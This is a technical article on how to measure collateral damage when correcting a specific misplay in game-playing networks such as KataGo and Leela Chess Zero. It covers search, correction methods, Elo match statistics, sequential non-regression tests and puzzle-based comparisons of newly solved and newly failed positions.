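# Measuring collateral damage when correcting a specific error in a game-playing network

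## Game-playing networks, their errors and the ways to correct them

A game-playing network is a neural network that takes a board position as input and returns numbers that a program uses to pick a move. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, both use one. Such a network can be strong overall and still misplay one kind of position so reliably that an opponent who knows about the error can exploit it to win. Developers can try to correct the error, but the network uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every position, so a change meant for one kind of position can worsen play in others.

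The *target error* is the mistake that the correction is meant to remove. *Collateral damage* is any drop in playing quality that the correction causes in positions that do not contain the target error. The network is called the *original network* before the correction and the *corrected network* after it.

### Policy, value and tree search

KataGo and Leela both follow the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). In this design, the network outputs a *policy*, which gives a probability for each move, and a *value*, which estimates who will win. Both outputs depend on the same internal layers, so a correction aimed at one can disturb the other.

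The program rarely plays straight from the policy. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree of positions examined so far. At every position it follows the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\sqrt{T}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $P_a$ is the policy's probability for the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $T$ is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, $Q_a$ is the average value estimate from positions reached through the move, and $c$ sets the policy's weight. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The program averages that value into $Q_a$ for every move on the path, flipping the sign at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss. When the budget runs out, the program plays the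 move that the search tried most often. *Visits* are the number of positions the search examines per move (also called nodes or simulations). With one visit, the program does effectively no search and plays the policy's top move.

The developers have the program play against itself. They then train the policy to reproduce the share of search visits that each move received, and the value to predict the result of the game. The policy is therefore a quick guess at what a search would find, and it can be wrong where the search is right.

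*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) gives an example from a Leela endgame in which moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The policy gives the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 0.1065 against 0.0974. On a scale where 1 is a certain win and 0 an even game, the value is 0.3477 after the winning move and 0.0067 after the drawing move. With $c = 1.745$ (Leela's default in a later version), ten visits in total and one visit so far to each queen move, the policy term in the formula favours the drawing move by about 0.025 and the value term favours the winning move by 0.341, so a few visits are enough to reverse the policy's choice.

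Search works here because the position after a good move is often easier to evaluate than the position before it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) measured this on 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela's policy gets wrong. On average, the value output gave the side to move a 21.6% chance of winning at the puzzle position and gave that side 75.6% after the solution move. The puzzles were chosen so that the engine solved none of them at one visit. It solved 53.7% at eight visits and 97.8% at 800.

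*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates it uses are accurate enough. In another of the endgames that Haque and colleagues examined, both the policy and the value favoured a drawing king move over a winning one, and the search needed about 12,000 visits to switch to the winning one. Sometimes no practical number of visits is enough. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit a wrong value in KataGo, and that opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

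Adding visits can also make the engine's choice worse before it gets better. In one pawn endgame, Leela's policy ranked the winning move first, searches of up to 1,600 visits picked a drawing move, and searches of 2,700 visits or more picked the winning move again. Whether the network "makes the mistake" in that position therefore depends on the number of visits.

The number of visits also determines what a test can detect. Haque and colleagues ran a strong and a weak version of Leela on all 1,579,833 positions they had collected with king and queen against king and rook. Using policy alone, without search, the strong network made 4,011 mistakes and the weak one 141,104. With 400 visits, the weak network made 3,750, slightly fewer than the strong network's policy alone. Search that can hide a gap that large can also hide the harm a correction does to the policy, so a test at one visit may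 expose harm that would never show in play at 800 visits.

### What makes an error specific

Most of a network's mistakes are scattered. An error is specific when someone can describe a class of positions in which the network reliably chooses a worse move or misjudges the winner. In Go, KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. In the games Wang and colleagues studied, it typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the opponent captured the group. In chess, Sandmann and colleagues found in their puzzles that Leela's policy often chooses a quiet move over a winning sacrifice.

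An error has to be described in terms of the board, so that people can construct new examples and test whether a correction carries over to them. Describing it only as "positions that the network gets wrong" gives them no way to do this. Ladders, a zigzag capturing sequence that beginners learn early in Go, are a suitable example because anyone who knows the rules can set up a new one. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, cite ladders as something the Go program ELF OpenGo often mishandled.

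The network must also err reliably within a class of positions, and it may not do so even when the class is easy to describe. In drawn positions with king and queen against king and rook, the strong Leela network's policy errs about 2% of the time. This is about thirteen times its error rate in won positions of the same endgame, but errors are still so rare that the material on the board is not enough to identify them. Sacrifices are a borderline case. Leela's policy solved 88.6% of 10,000 general puzzles, and 26% of the solved ones involve a sacrifice, which gives about 2,300 solved sacrifices compared with 1,140 failures of every kind. "Positions that call for a sacrifice" therefore describes the errors too broadly, and a correction built on it will also act on many positions that needed no correction.

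Testing whether a correction made a network worse also requires a definition of "worse". Haque and colleagues count a move as a mistake only if it changes the result under perfect play, such as from a win to a draw, so a slower win doesn't count. They can do this because endgame tablebases list the exact outcome of every chess position with up to seven pieces. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used an exact solver on Go endgames and graded the moves in two ways. On 125 positions, KataGo's policy chose a move that kept the best result 92.6% of the time, but it found the move with the greatest local gain only 82.4% of the time. Because a network's score depends on the standard used, the tester has to choose the standard before the correction.

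### Three kinds of correction

**Further training** continues the process that produced the network, with extra material on the target error. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with ring-shaped groups. Training can change every weight in whatever way reduces the training error, so the developers control the material but have little control over where in the network the change occurs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, used a larger share in one of their defences, with 18% of training games played against an opponent that exploited the error. They kept ordinary self-play for the rest to preserve the network's other abilities.

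A **weight edit** is a permanent change to chosen parameters, made without ordinary training. The editor picks a part of the network, such as one matrix in one layer, and calculates the change that would give the desired output in the chosen positions. Although only that part changes, the edit can affect the output in other positions, because the network uses the same parameters to evaluate every position.

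An **activation edit** changes the network's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. Sandmann and colleagues added one fixed vector to the signals of all 64 squares after a late layer of Leela, which made the policy less sensitive to the opponent's threats. On the 10,000 general puzzles, the policy then solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. Removing the vector restores the original network exactly, whereas the other two methods allow this only if someone has kept a copy. While the edit is on, though, it acts in every position, including those where the opponent's threats are real.

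Developers can also add a rule outside the network. Wang and colleagues completely stopped one attack on KataGo by forbidding the program to pass while a pass could still change the result. The rule left the network unchanged, including its wrong preference for passing, so it repairs the program but is not a correction in the sense used here.

### Three questions and three sets of positions

A test has to check separately whether the target error is gone, whether it is also gone in positions that the developers did not use for the correction, and whether everything else is unchanged.

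A network's success against a known attack is little evidence that it can handle variants of that attack or still play ordinary games well. After extra training, KataGo defended well against the attack that had prompted it. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents, which beat the network using differently shaped rings that a human player would find no harder to handle than the old ones. Testing only the known attack would have suggested that the error was corrected. A network could also solve every ring-shaped position, old and new, by treating all large groups as weak, and lose ordinary games as a result.

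The tester gets the answers from three sets of positions. The *target set* contains positions with the target error. Before the correction, the tester divides this set into a part to use and a part to hold back. The *nearby set* contains positions made by applying a small, stated change to corrected positions. The *general set* contains positions from ordinary play, collected without regard to the error.

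Some small changes to a position preserve the error and others remove it, so the nearby set can test both whether the correction carries over to similar positions and whether it leaves correct judgements unchanged. Rotating a Go board changes neither the rules nor the right answer, so a corrected network that handles a ring in one corner should handle the same ring in another. Chess positions can't be rotated this way, because pawns move in one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board. Moving a single stone may break the ring open. The original network's judgement of that new position may have been correct, in which case the corrected network should keep it.

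| Positions | Question | Result to hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Target set, used for the correction | Is the target error gone? | Right move or right winner |
| Target set, held back | Is it gone in positions not used? | Right move or right winner |
| Nearby set, error still present | Is it gone in positions not used? | Right move or right winner |
| Nearby set, error taken away | Is everything else unchanged? | Play no worse than the original network's |
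| General set | Is everything else unchanged? | Play no worse than the original network's |

The criterion in the last two rows is that play gets "no worse", although the question was whether it stays "unchanged", because a successful correction should change some of the play in those positions.

### Changed behaviour and damage

Suppose a Go network has to choose between move A, which leads to a ring-shaped group that the opponent can capture, and move B, which leads to an ordinary game. The original network estimates a 98% chance of winning after A and a 70% chance after B, and its policy gives A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40%. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the value of a position should equal the average of the values after each move, weighted by the policy. Here that is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70%, or about 87%.

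Now a correction teaches the network that the ring is lost, and the estimate after A falls to 5%. The earlier position is then worth 31% under the old policy, but the policy should change too, and if it settles on B the position is worth 70%. So the correction should change both the policy and the value estimate in a position where no ring exists yet. Even with the old policy, a search would find the low value after A and shift its visits to B. The same reasoning applies to earlier moves, with a weaker effect at each step back. These changes are intended, so a test that counts every altered move outside the target set as damage would overstate the damage.

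The opposite mistake is to excuse every such change. A corrected network might give up territory to avoid rings even when the group is safe. A list of altered moves does not distinguish this kind of harmful change from a justified one. Changed behaviour therefore counts as damage only when a stronger judge finds the new move or estimate worse than the old one.

A tablebase shows exactly which moves are correct in chess endgames with few pieces, and an exact solver does the same in some Go endgames. A book's answer key is less reliable. Shih and colleagues ran solvers on a problem for which a well-known Go book gives a single correct first move, and the solvers proved that another move also works. If a corrected network switched from the book's move to the other one, it would lose a point on a test that uses the book's answers, even though its play would be no worse.

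For most positions, the best move can only be estimated with another engine or with the original network using many more visits, and extra visits do not guarantee a better answer. Husna and Müller raised KataGo's search from 100 to 102,400 visits on endgames with known solutions. The strong network's success rate first rose and then fell, and in one problem KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one as the search continued. Their endgames are unusual in having many small regions of nearly equal value, so this may happen less often in the middle of a game.

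A judge that shares the target error is a worse problem. Even at ten million visits, the original KataGo would mark many correct changes around ring-shaped groups as blunders. Switching to a different engine may not help, since human players have beaten several other Go programs with the same attack. For positions that lead to the target error, the tester needs a judge known to judge them correctly. This may be a solver or a human expert, or the tester may be able to play the capture out on the board.

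## Testing general strength with matches

Developers usually check for damage to ordinary play by having the corrected network play a match against the original. Nobody has to judge individual moves, because the rules decide who won each game, and positions come up about as often as they do in normal play. A match measures *general strength*, meaning how well a network scores in ordinary games against a stated set of opponents. Tseng and colleagues repaired a KataGo network by further training, and it lost some of this strength.

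### From the match score to an Elo difference

A network's match score $s$ is its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players, links scores to ratings. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) gives the expected score of player A against player B as

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. To go from a match to a rating gap, put the observed score $s$ in place of $E_A$ and solve for $D = R_A - R_B$:

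$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 50% gives a gap of 0 and a score of 64% gives a gap of 100.

The error bar comes from the spread of single results. A game counts 1, ½ or 0, so if the network wins a share $w$ of its games and draws a share $d$, the variance of one result is $w + d/4 - s^2$. In an even match this equals $(1-d)/4$, and the standard error of the score after $N$ games is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1-d)/N}$. Near an even score, one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo (the exact slope is $1600/\ln 10 \approx 695$ Elo for the whole range from 0 to 1). Multiplying the two and taking 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% margin in Elo:

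$$\pm\,681\sqrt{\frac{1-d}{N}}$$

With 1,000 games and no draws, the margin is a little over 21 Elo. Reducing it to 5 Elo takes about 18,500 games, or about 7,400 if 60% of the games are drawn. The real saving from draws is smaller, because two engines that draw most of their games also score closer to 50%, so the difference to detect is smaller too.

DeepMind built a match test into the training of AlphaGo Zero (2017). Each new checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) played 400 games against the best one so far, with 1,600 simulations per move, and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. That threshold corresponds to a 35 Elo advantage and lies two standard errors above an even score. A checkpoint of equal strength therefore had roughly a one in forty chance of passing, and one that was 35 Elo stronger had about an even chance. This is a reasonable way to avoid promoting a network by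 luck, but it would be a poor test for damage, because an equal network and one that is 20 Elo weaker would both almost always fail. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the test and updated a single network continuously.

### Openings and colours

Two networks that always play their top move will repeat the same game whenever they start from the same position, so a thousand such games provide only one result. Testers therefore start the games from a list of different openings.

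Testers also play each opening twice, with colours reversed, because one side usually has an advantage. According to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, White scores about 54 to 56% in chess. That is equivalent to an advantage of 28 to 42 Elo. The effect can be much larger for a particular pair of players. In *AlphaDDA*, Fujita (2021) tested versions of AlphaZero that adjust their own strength. In Othello, one version won 90% of 50 games against a simple search program when it moved first and 28% of 50 when it moved second.

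Counting results by pair also reduces the error bar. Suppose an opening favours White so heavily that White wins both games. Each engine then has a win and a loss, which looks like random variation if the games are counted separately but is simply an even score if they are counted as a pair. Fishtest, the testing platform for the open-source chess engine Stockfish, counts results by pair. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* distinguishes five outcomes for a pair, from two losses to two wins, and reports that this method needs substantially fewer games.

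A Stockfish test from August 2026 shows how many games pairing can save. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) reproduces the test's record. The version with the change played 253,488 games at the longer time control against the version without it, winning 65,927, losing 65,943 and drawing the rest. The pairs consisted of 95 double losses, 27,128 with a loss and a draw, 72,307 even pairs, 27,126 with a win and a draw, and 88 double wins. Treating the games as independent gives a difference of −0.02 Elo with a margin of error of 0.98. Using the pairs leaves the difference unchanged but reduces the margin to 0.63. A test without pairing would have needed about 2.4 times as many games to reach that margin.

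Pairing games may help much less in other tests. Kai Laskos, replying to Michel (2018) in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, used mostly balanced openings and found that pairing cut the error by only 6% at 300,000 positions per move. Pairing helps more with lopsided openings, which Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends for strong engines because they also produce fewer draws.

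### Sequential tests

A tester who watches the score and stops when it looks good will accept too many bad changes. A sequential probability ratio test lets the tester check the score after every pair of games without this problem. The tester chooses two Elo differences in advance, a lower and an upper one. As results come in, the program updates a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the upper value fits them than the lower one. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the change passes when the ratio reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ and fails when it reaches −2.94.

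The two bounds determine what passing means. To show a gain, a Stockfish change has to pass with bounds of 0 and 2 at a short time control (10 seconds per game plus 0.1 per move), then with bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 at a long one (60 seconds plus 0.6). Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251117-1300* (2025) records a new evaluation network that passed both tests in November 2025. The tests took 210,452 games in all, and the network's scores correspond to gains of 1.6 and 1.4 Elo. A *non-regression* test, which checks that a change does not lose too much strength, uses bounds of −1.75 and 0.25. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* reserves it for code simplifications and, with prior approval, for special cases such as bug fixes. A correction to a network is closest to a bug fix, since it is meant to remove an error and only has to maintain general strength.

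Fishtest states its bounds in *normalized Elo*, which divides the score margin by the spread of the results:

$$t = \frac{s - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{normalized Elo} \approx 347\,t$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one game's result, estimated from the pairs. In an even match without draws or pairing effects, $\sigma$ is ½ and normalized Elo equals ordinary Elo. In the August 2026 test $\sigma$ was 0.233, so the lower bound of −1.75 corresponds to a loss of about 0.8 ordinary Elo. When the differences are small, the log-likelihood ratio after $N$ games is approximately

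$$N\,(t_1 - t_0)\left(t - \frac{t_0 + t_1}{2}\right)$$

where $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the bounds divided by 347. Entering the counts from that test gives 2.95, the same figure that the developers reported. The change passed despite having lost 16 more games than it won, because the result was well above the midpoint between the bounds.

Few people correcting a network can play a quarter of a million games. The Chessprogramming Wiki lists wider bounds for weaker engines, and the expected number of games for each choice can be calculated. The last two columns of the table below are based on the standard random-walk approximation, with all the bounds treated as normalized Elo and the change assumed to have no effect.

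| Non-regression bounds | Suggested for | Chance that a harmless change fails | Average games for a harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 and 0.25 | Stockfish | 10% | 190,000 |
| −3 and 1 | Top 30 engines | 19% | 56,000 |
| −5 and 0 | Top 200 engines | 5% | 26,000 |
| −10 and 0 | All others | 5% | 6,400 |

A correction can pass the test and still lose a little strength. A change whose true effect is exactly halfway between the bounds passes half the time, so if each correction is tested only against the one before, small losses can add up to a noticeable drop. Testing against outside engines carries a similar risk if the tester keeps changing the bounds, as Andrew Grant describes in the forum thread *SPRT when not used for self testing*. A change that passes as "worth at least 5 Elo" may be worth 30. If the tester then raises the bounds by only 5, the next change can lose strength and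 still pass. A fixed reference avoids both problems. The website Next Chess Move, for example, plays each development build of Stockfish 20,000 times against the same old release.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no damage"

Suppose the corrected network scores 49% in 400 drawless games. The estimated difference is −7 Elo, with an interval from −41 to +27. This difference is not statistically significant, but it would be wrong to report that the correction did no damage, because the result is also compatible with a loss of 40 Elo.

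Small matches often miss real losses in strength, so a tester could make almost any correction look harmless by playing few enough games. A corrected network that is 20 Elo weaker than the original should score 47.1% against it. Over 1,000 games without draws, that is 1.8 standard errors below an even score, and the usual 5% significance test would detect the loss only 44% of the time.

Testers can decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and claim that the damage is no greater only if the whole confidence interval for the Elo change lies above that threshold. With a tolerance of 10 Elo, the interval must lie above −10, so a result of −7 ± 34 is inconclusive, while −2 ± 5 supports the claim. Non-regression bounds apply the same idea to sequential tests, with the lower bound set at the loss the tester wants to rule out. Both methods require evidence that the corrected network hasn't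 lost too much strength, so playing too few games makes the claim harder to support.

### Damage in rare positions

A match averages over all the positions that come up, so severe damage in a rare kind of position barely changes the result. Suppose a correction spoils play in positions that occur in 0.5% of games, and half of the wins in those games become losses. Even if the original network won every one of them, the overall score falls by only 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 1.7 Elo. If it won half of them, the loss is 0.9 Elo. Near an even score the general rule is

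$$\Delta D \approx -695\, f\, \Delta s$$

where $f$ is the share of games that reach a damaged position and $\Delta s$ is the drop in score within those games. The margin of error shrinks to 1.7 Elo only after about 154,000 drawless games. A non-regression test with bounds of −5 and 0 would pass this network about seven times in ten.

A Stockfish change from August 2026 shows the same effect with an improvement. It was meant to make the engine better at finding forced checkmates. On 6,554 positions with a known mate, the engine found 3,098 mates without the change and 3,155 with it. On a smaller set of 280, the count fell from 150 to 141. Neither difference is visible in the match result of −0.02 Elo.

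The share $f$ depends on what the opponent plays, and an opponent who knows about the damage can aim for it. If every game reached such a position, the damage in the example would turn an even score into 25%, a loss of 191 Elo. How often the original target error occurs also depends on the opponent's play. It is usually rare in ordinary games, so removing it may add almost nothing to the match score. A match result also shows only the net effect, so a correction that gains 3 Elo by removing the target error and loses 3 Elo through collateral damage will look neutral.

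Matches are much better at detecting damage that affects play everywhere. Fujita deliberately caused such damage with dropout, which disables randomly chosen units of a network. He applied it to the layers that produce the policy and value outputs of AlphaZero-style networks for Connect4, Othello and 6×6 Othello. At each dropout level, the network played 50 games against each of five opponents with fixed ratings, moving first in half of the games. Its Elo fell in all three games as the share of disabled units rose, but even at 95% it was still stronger than a player choosing random moves.

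With 250 games per level, the margin of error is about 43 Elo even if the opponents are close in strength, and about 96 Elo for any single opponent. The experiment shows a clear downward trend but gives little information about mild damage. Dropout also affects search differently from a bad weight edit, which produces the same error every time. Dropout normally disables a new random set of units at each evaluation, so a search averages over many different errors.

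### Choosing the opponents

Playing the corrected network directly against the original takes the fewest games. If both play an outside engine instead, the errors of the two results add up, so each network needs twice as many games for the same precision, or four times as many in total. Michel calls this common wisdom among engine testers, but points out that it assumes the two sets of results are uncorrelated.

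However, a direct match can miss some of the damage, because the original network shares most of the corrected network's tendencies and may never lead the game into the positions that the correction spoiled. Other opponents might, and a single Elo number can't capture this difference between opponents. The Elo formula assumes that strength is *transitive*, so if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A should be 200 above C.

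Fujita's results show that the assumption can fail badly. One of his adjustable players, AlphaDDA1, is AlphaZero with a search that shrinks when the value output favours its own side. The table shows the rating that each of AlphaDDA1's Connect4 results would imply on its own, based on 100 games per opponent. The two "plain search" opponents use tree search with random playouts and no network.

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | AlphaDDA1's score | Implied rating of AlphaDDA1 |
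|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1978 | 50% | 1978 |
| Plain search, 300 simulations | 1731 | 23% | 1521 |
| Plain search, 100 simulations | 1506 | 46% | 1478 |
| Minimax search, depth 3 | 1355 | 69.5% | 1498 |
| Random moves | 931 | 98% | 1607 |

AlphaDDA1 drew 96 of its 100 games against AlphaZero but lost 76 games to the stronger plain search program, which is 247 points below AlphaZero. A tester who used only AlphaZero as the opponent would therefore wrongly conclude that AlphaDDA1 had lost no strength. The likely reason for the difference is that AlphaDDA1 cuts its search to as few as seven simulations when it is confident of winning, which happens less often in balanced games against AlphaZero. In one game that Fujita shows, it cut its search, overlooked an immediate threat and lost.

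AlphaDDA1 is an extreme case because its weakness is deliberate. But a correction can also do harm only in a certain kind of position, and the measured loss then depends on which opponents lead the game into such positions. A direct match is a sensible start, followed by matches against a few engines with different styles. Scores should be reported separately for each opponent, since an average can hide a sharp drop against one of them.

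### Search and move selection

The way networks pick their moves also affects their measured strength. For example, Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between policies taken from a single Leela network. They read out one policy from the input and one from each of the 15 layers by switching off everything that later layers would have added. These 16 policies played each other without search, starting from 200 standard openings per pairing. In one version, each policy played its top move, with one game per side. In the other, each policy drew its moves at random according to its probabilities, with five games per side. The program BayesElo then fitted all the ratings together.

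They also let the policies play on the public chess site Lichess, where random selection was limited to the first five moves.

| Setting | Policy one layer before the end | Full network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, top move | 1670 | 2268 | 598 |
| Tournament, sampled moves | 1119 | 1367 | 248 |
| Lichess, bullet | 1622 | 2306 | 684 |
| Lichess, blitz | 1482 | 2099 | 617 |
| Lichess, rapid | 1637 | 2237 | 600 |

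The same two policies are 598 rating points apart with top-move play and 248 apart with sampled moves, which gives the stronger policy an expected score of 97% and 81% respectively. When both sides sample, each sometimes plays a bad move by chance, and the stronger one loses some games it was winning. The absolute ratings in the first two rows are not comparable because only the top-move tournament included an outside player with a fixed rating.

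The larger gap is also harder to measure precisely. At a score of 97%, a small change in the score changes the rating a lot. For a single pairing of 400 games with no draws, the margin of error would be nearly 100 Elo. A joint fit narrows it by using results against the other policies. A damage test should therefore avoid opponents that the network almost always beats.

Playing the top move and sampling moves each miss something, so neither is the right choice in general. Suppose a correction lowers the probability of the best move from 90% to 60% and leaves it in first place. Top-move play doesn't change, but a network that samples its moves now departs from the best move 40% of the time instead of 10%. The change also affects a tree search guided by those probabilities.

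More search stops adding strength beyond a certain budget. In Fujita's experiments, AlphaZero's Elo in Connect4 showed no significant change beyond 40 simulations per move, and in Othello it levelled off at about 200. You can probably learn little about the policy from a match at a search budget well above that point, so it helps to run one match at one visit per move and another at the budget people will use.

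The search limit can change which player tests as stronger. Laskos found a development version of Stockfish to be 8 ± 3 Elo stronger than an earlier release when both had equal time, but 5 ± 4 Elo weaker when both examined 10,000 positions per move. In May 2026, Stockfish's developers reverted a change after noticing that the code had passed its non-regression test at the long time control but not at the short one, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026). Equal time and equal visits are nearly the same condition for two networks of the same size. However, an activation edit that needs extra computation in every position gives the edited network fewer visits per second, and a match at equal visits doesn't measure the effect of that slowdown.

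## Testing on held-out puzzles

A match can easily miss damage that occurs only in rare positions. A *puzzle suite*, a fixed list of positions with known answers, can include thousands of positions of a rare type, and both networks must answer every one. The suite is *held out* if nobody used its puzzles to make or tune the correction. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested chess networks on 10,000 Lichess puzzles in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, and Sandmann and colleagues later used the same puzzles to test Leela.

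### Scoring a puzzle

Lichess makes its puzzles from games played on the site. Its developers went through 600 million games, had Stockfish re-analyse the interesting positions, and kept lines in which the solver has only one good move at each turn. By July 2026 they had 6,057,356 puzzles. Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty by treating every attempt as a rated game between the solver and the puzzle. The ratings in the set of 10,000 run from 399 to 2867.

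To score a network, the tester shows it the position, compares its move with the solution, plays the opponent's listed reply and continues to the end of the line. Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the network finds every move. A network that finds each move with 95% probability therefore solves 86% of three-move puzzles. Checking only the first move would be easier but would miss damage that appears later in the line.

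This rule needs one exception, for positions with several checkmates in one move. Lichess accepts any of them, and Sandmann and colleagues also count a puzzle as solved if the network finds all the moves or gives checkmate. Without this exception, a corrected network that switched from one mate to another would appear to have lost an ability.

Even with the exception, a network can fail a puzzle and still be winning, because Lichess requires only that every other move makes the position considerably worse. The tester should use a strong engine to check the puzzles that only the original network solves, to see which of the corrected network's moves change the likely result.

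Without search, a network that plays its top move should give the same answer each time, so any changed answer comes from the correction. A search on several processor threads can vary from run to run, so it helps to run the original network twice and count the answers that change without the correction.

In Go, the closest equivalent is the life-and-death problem, in which one side has to save or kill a group of stones. The answer keys for these problems need more checking, because the solvers that Shih and colleagues ran disagreed with Cho Chikun's *Life and Death Dictionary* on two of seven problems. The solvers themselves misjudge some rare patterns, and they tend to secure a group's life directly where a human player would also try to take territory. *TsuGO* (2026) is a newer set of life-and-death problems, built to study how language models organise a search rather than to test Go strength.

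A life-and-death problem covers only part of the board, while a Go network chooses among all the legal points. Testers therefore have to fill in the rest of the board so that the group's fate decides the game. Otherwise, the network may be right to play elsewhere. For ring-shaped groups, testers can take positions from games in which an attacker beat KataGo, and these positions belong in the target set.

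### Newly solved and newly failed puzzles

Suppose the original network solves 8,860 of 10,000 puzzles and the corrected network solves 8,880. The solve rate has risen from 88.6% to 88.8%, which looks harmless. The same two rates could result from 20 newly solved puzzles and no failures, or from 1,020 newly solved and 1,000 newly failed. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to compare the networks puzzle by puzzle. Here is one possible result:

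| | Corrected network solves | Corrected network fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original network solves** | 8,820 | 40 (newly failed) |
| **Original network fails** | 60 (newly solved) | 1,080 |

Researchers who study model updates call a newly failed item a *negative flip* and calculate the rate of these flips in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of newly failed items by the number of all items, which gives 0.40% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 0.45%. The second rate is the chance that the network now fails a puzzle it could solve before. The two rates differ more when the original network is weak, so a report should give the counts.

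With $g$ newly solved puzzles, $b$ newly failed ones and $n$ puzzles in total, the net gain is $(g-b)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+b-\frac{(g-b)^2}{n}}$$

In the example, 1% of the answers changed, but the net gain is 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.1. Treating the two solve rates as if they came from separate sets of puzzles would give a standard error of 0.45 points, because it ignores that the same puzzles were easy or hard for both networks.

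McNemar's test uses only the puzzles whose result changed. If the correction has no net effect, each of them is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the statistic

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(g-b)^2}{g+b}$$

exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here it is $20^2/100 = 4$, and the p-value is 0.046. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.057, which falls on the other side of the usual 5% threshold. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions and found the exact one too cautious. They favour the simple formula or a *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. The mid-p value here is 0.046.

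The test checks whether gains and losses balance, so it does not measure damage. If 500 of 10,000 puzzles are newly solved and 500 are newly failed, the statistic is zero even though the correction has changed the result on a tenth of the puzzles. The rate of newly failed puzzles therefore needs its own confidence interval. For 40 new failures in 10,000 puzzles, the 95% interval is about 0.29% to 0.54%.

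Puzzles that contain the target error can also distort the result. Suppose they account for 45 of the 60 newly solved puzzles and none of the newly failed ones. Outside the target error, the correction gained 15 puzzles and lost 40. The statistic for these remaining puzzles is 11.4, with a p-value below 0.001, which is clear evidence of damage even though the full suite appeared to show an improvement. The tester should therefore remove puzzles that contain the target error before measuring collateral damage.

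A small net gain is a reason to check the individual answers. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that language model updates caused more negative flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, when the new version improved less on the old one. Those updates replaced the whole model, so a narrow correction may cause far fewer flips. But a narrow correction usually has little effect on the overall solve rate, and that rate is least informative when it changes little.

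### When no puzzle newly fails

A tester who finds no newly failed puzzles can still only put an upper limit on the damage. If the true rate of new failures is $\pi$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent puzzles is $(1-\pi)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the limit for medical trials with no adverse events. Setting the chance equal to 5% gives

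$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. Only puzzles that the original network solved can newly fail, so $n$ is 8,860 in the example and the limit is 0.034%, or about one in 3,000. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 previously solved puzzles with no new failures. Lichess has enough puzzles for that, and a network without search can answer them quickly.

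The limit applies only to the kind of puzzle in the sample, and only if the puzzles are independent. Two puzzles from neighbouring moves of one game are not independent.

### Themes and difficulty

Damage may be concentrated in one type of puzzle, so testers split the results by theme. Lichess tags each puzzle with themes such as fork, pin or sacrifice, and a puzzle can have several. Some themes are rare in a random sample. Based on the counts in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes*, a sample of 10,000 would include about 740 sacrifices and 100 cases of zugzwang, where every move makes the position worse. It would include only about two underpromotions, where a pawn becomes something other than a queen. If both stay solved, the tester has learned almost nothing about that theme. Drawing 1,000 puzzles from each theme works better, and the full database has enough underpromotions (1,173) to do this. The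 tester then has to weight the themes by their real frequency when calculating an overall rate.

Checking more themes produces more false alarms. With 60 themes and a 5% threshold, a harmless correction produces three apparent effects on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.083% here. It remains valid when themes overlap, but it makes real damage harder to detect. If every changed answer in a theme is a new failure, six failures are significant at 5% in the exact test, but the stricter threshold requires twelve. A tester can avoid much of this loss of sensitivity by naming a few themes in advance, based on what the correction is likely to disturb, and then retesting any surprising results from the other themes on fresh puzzles.

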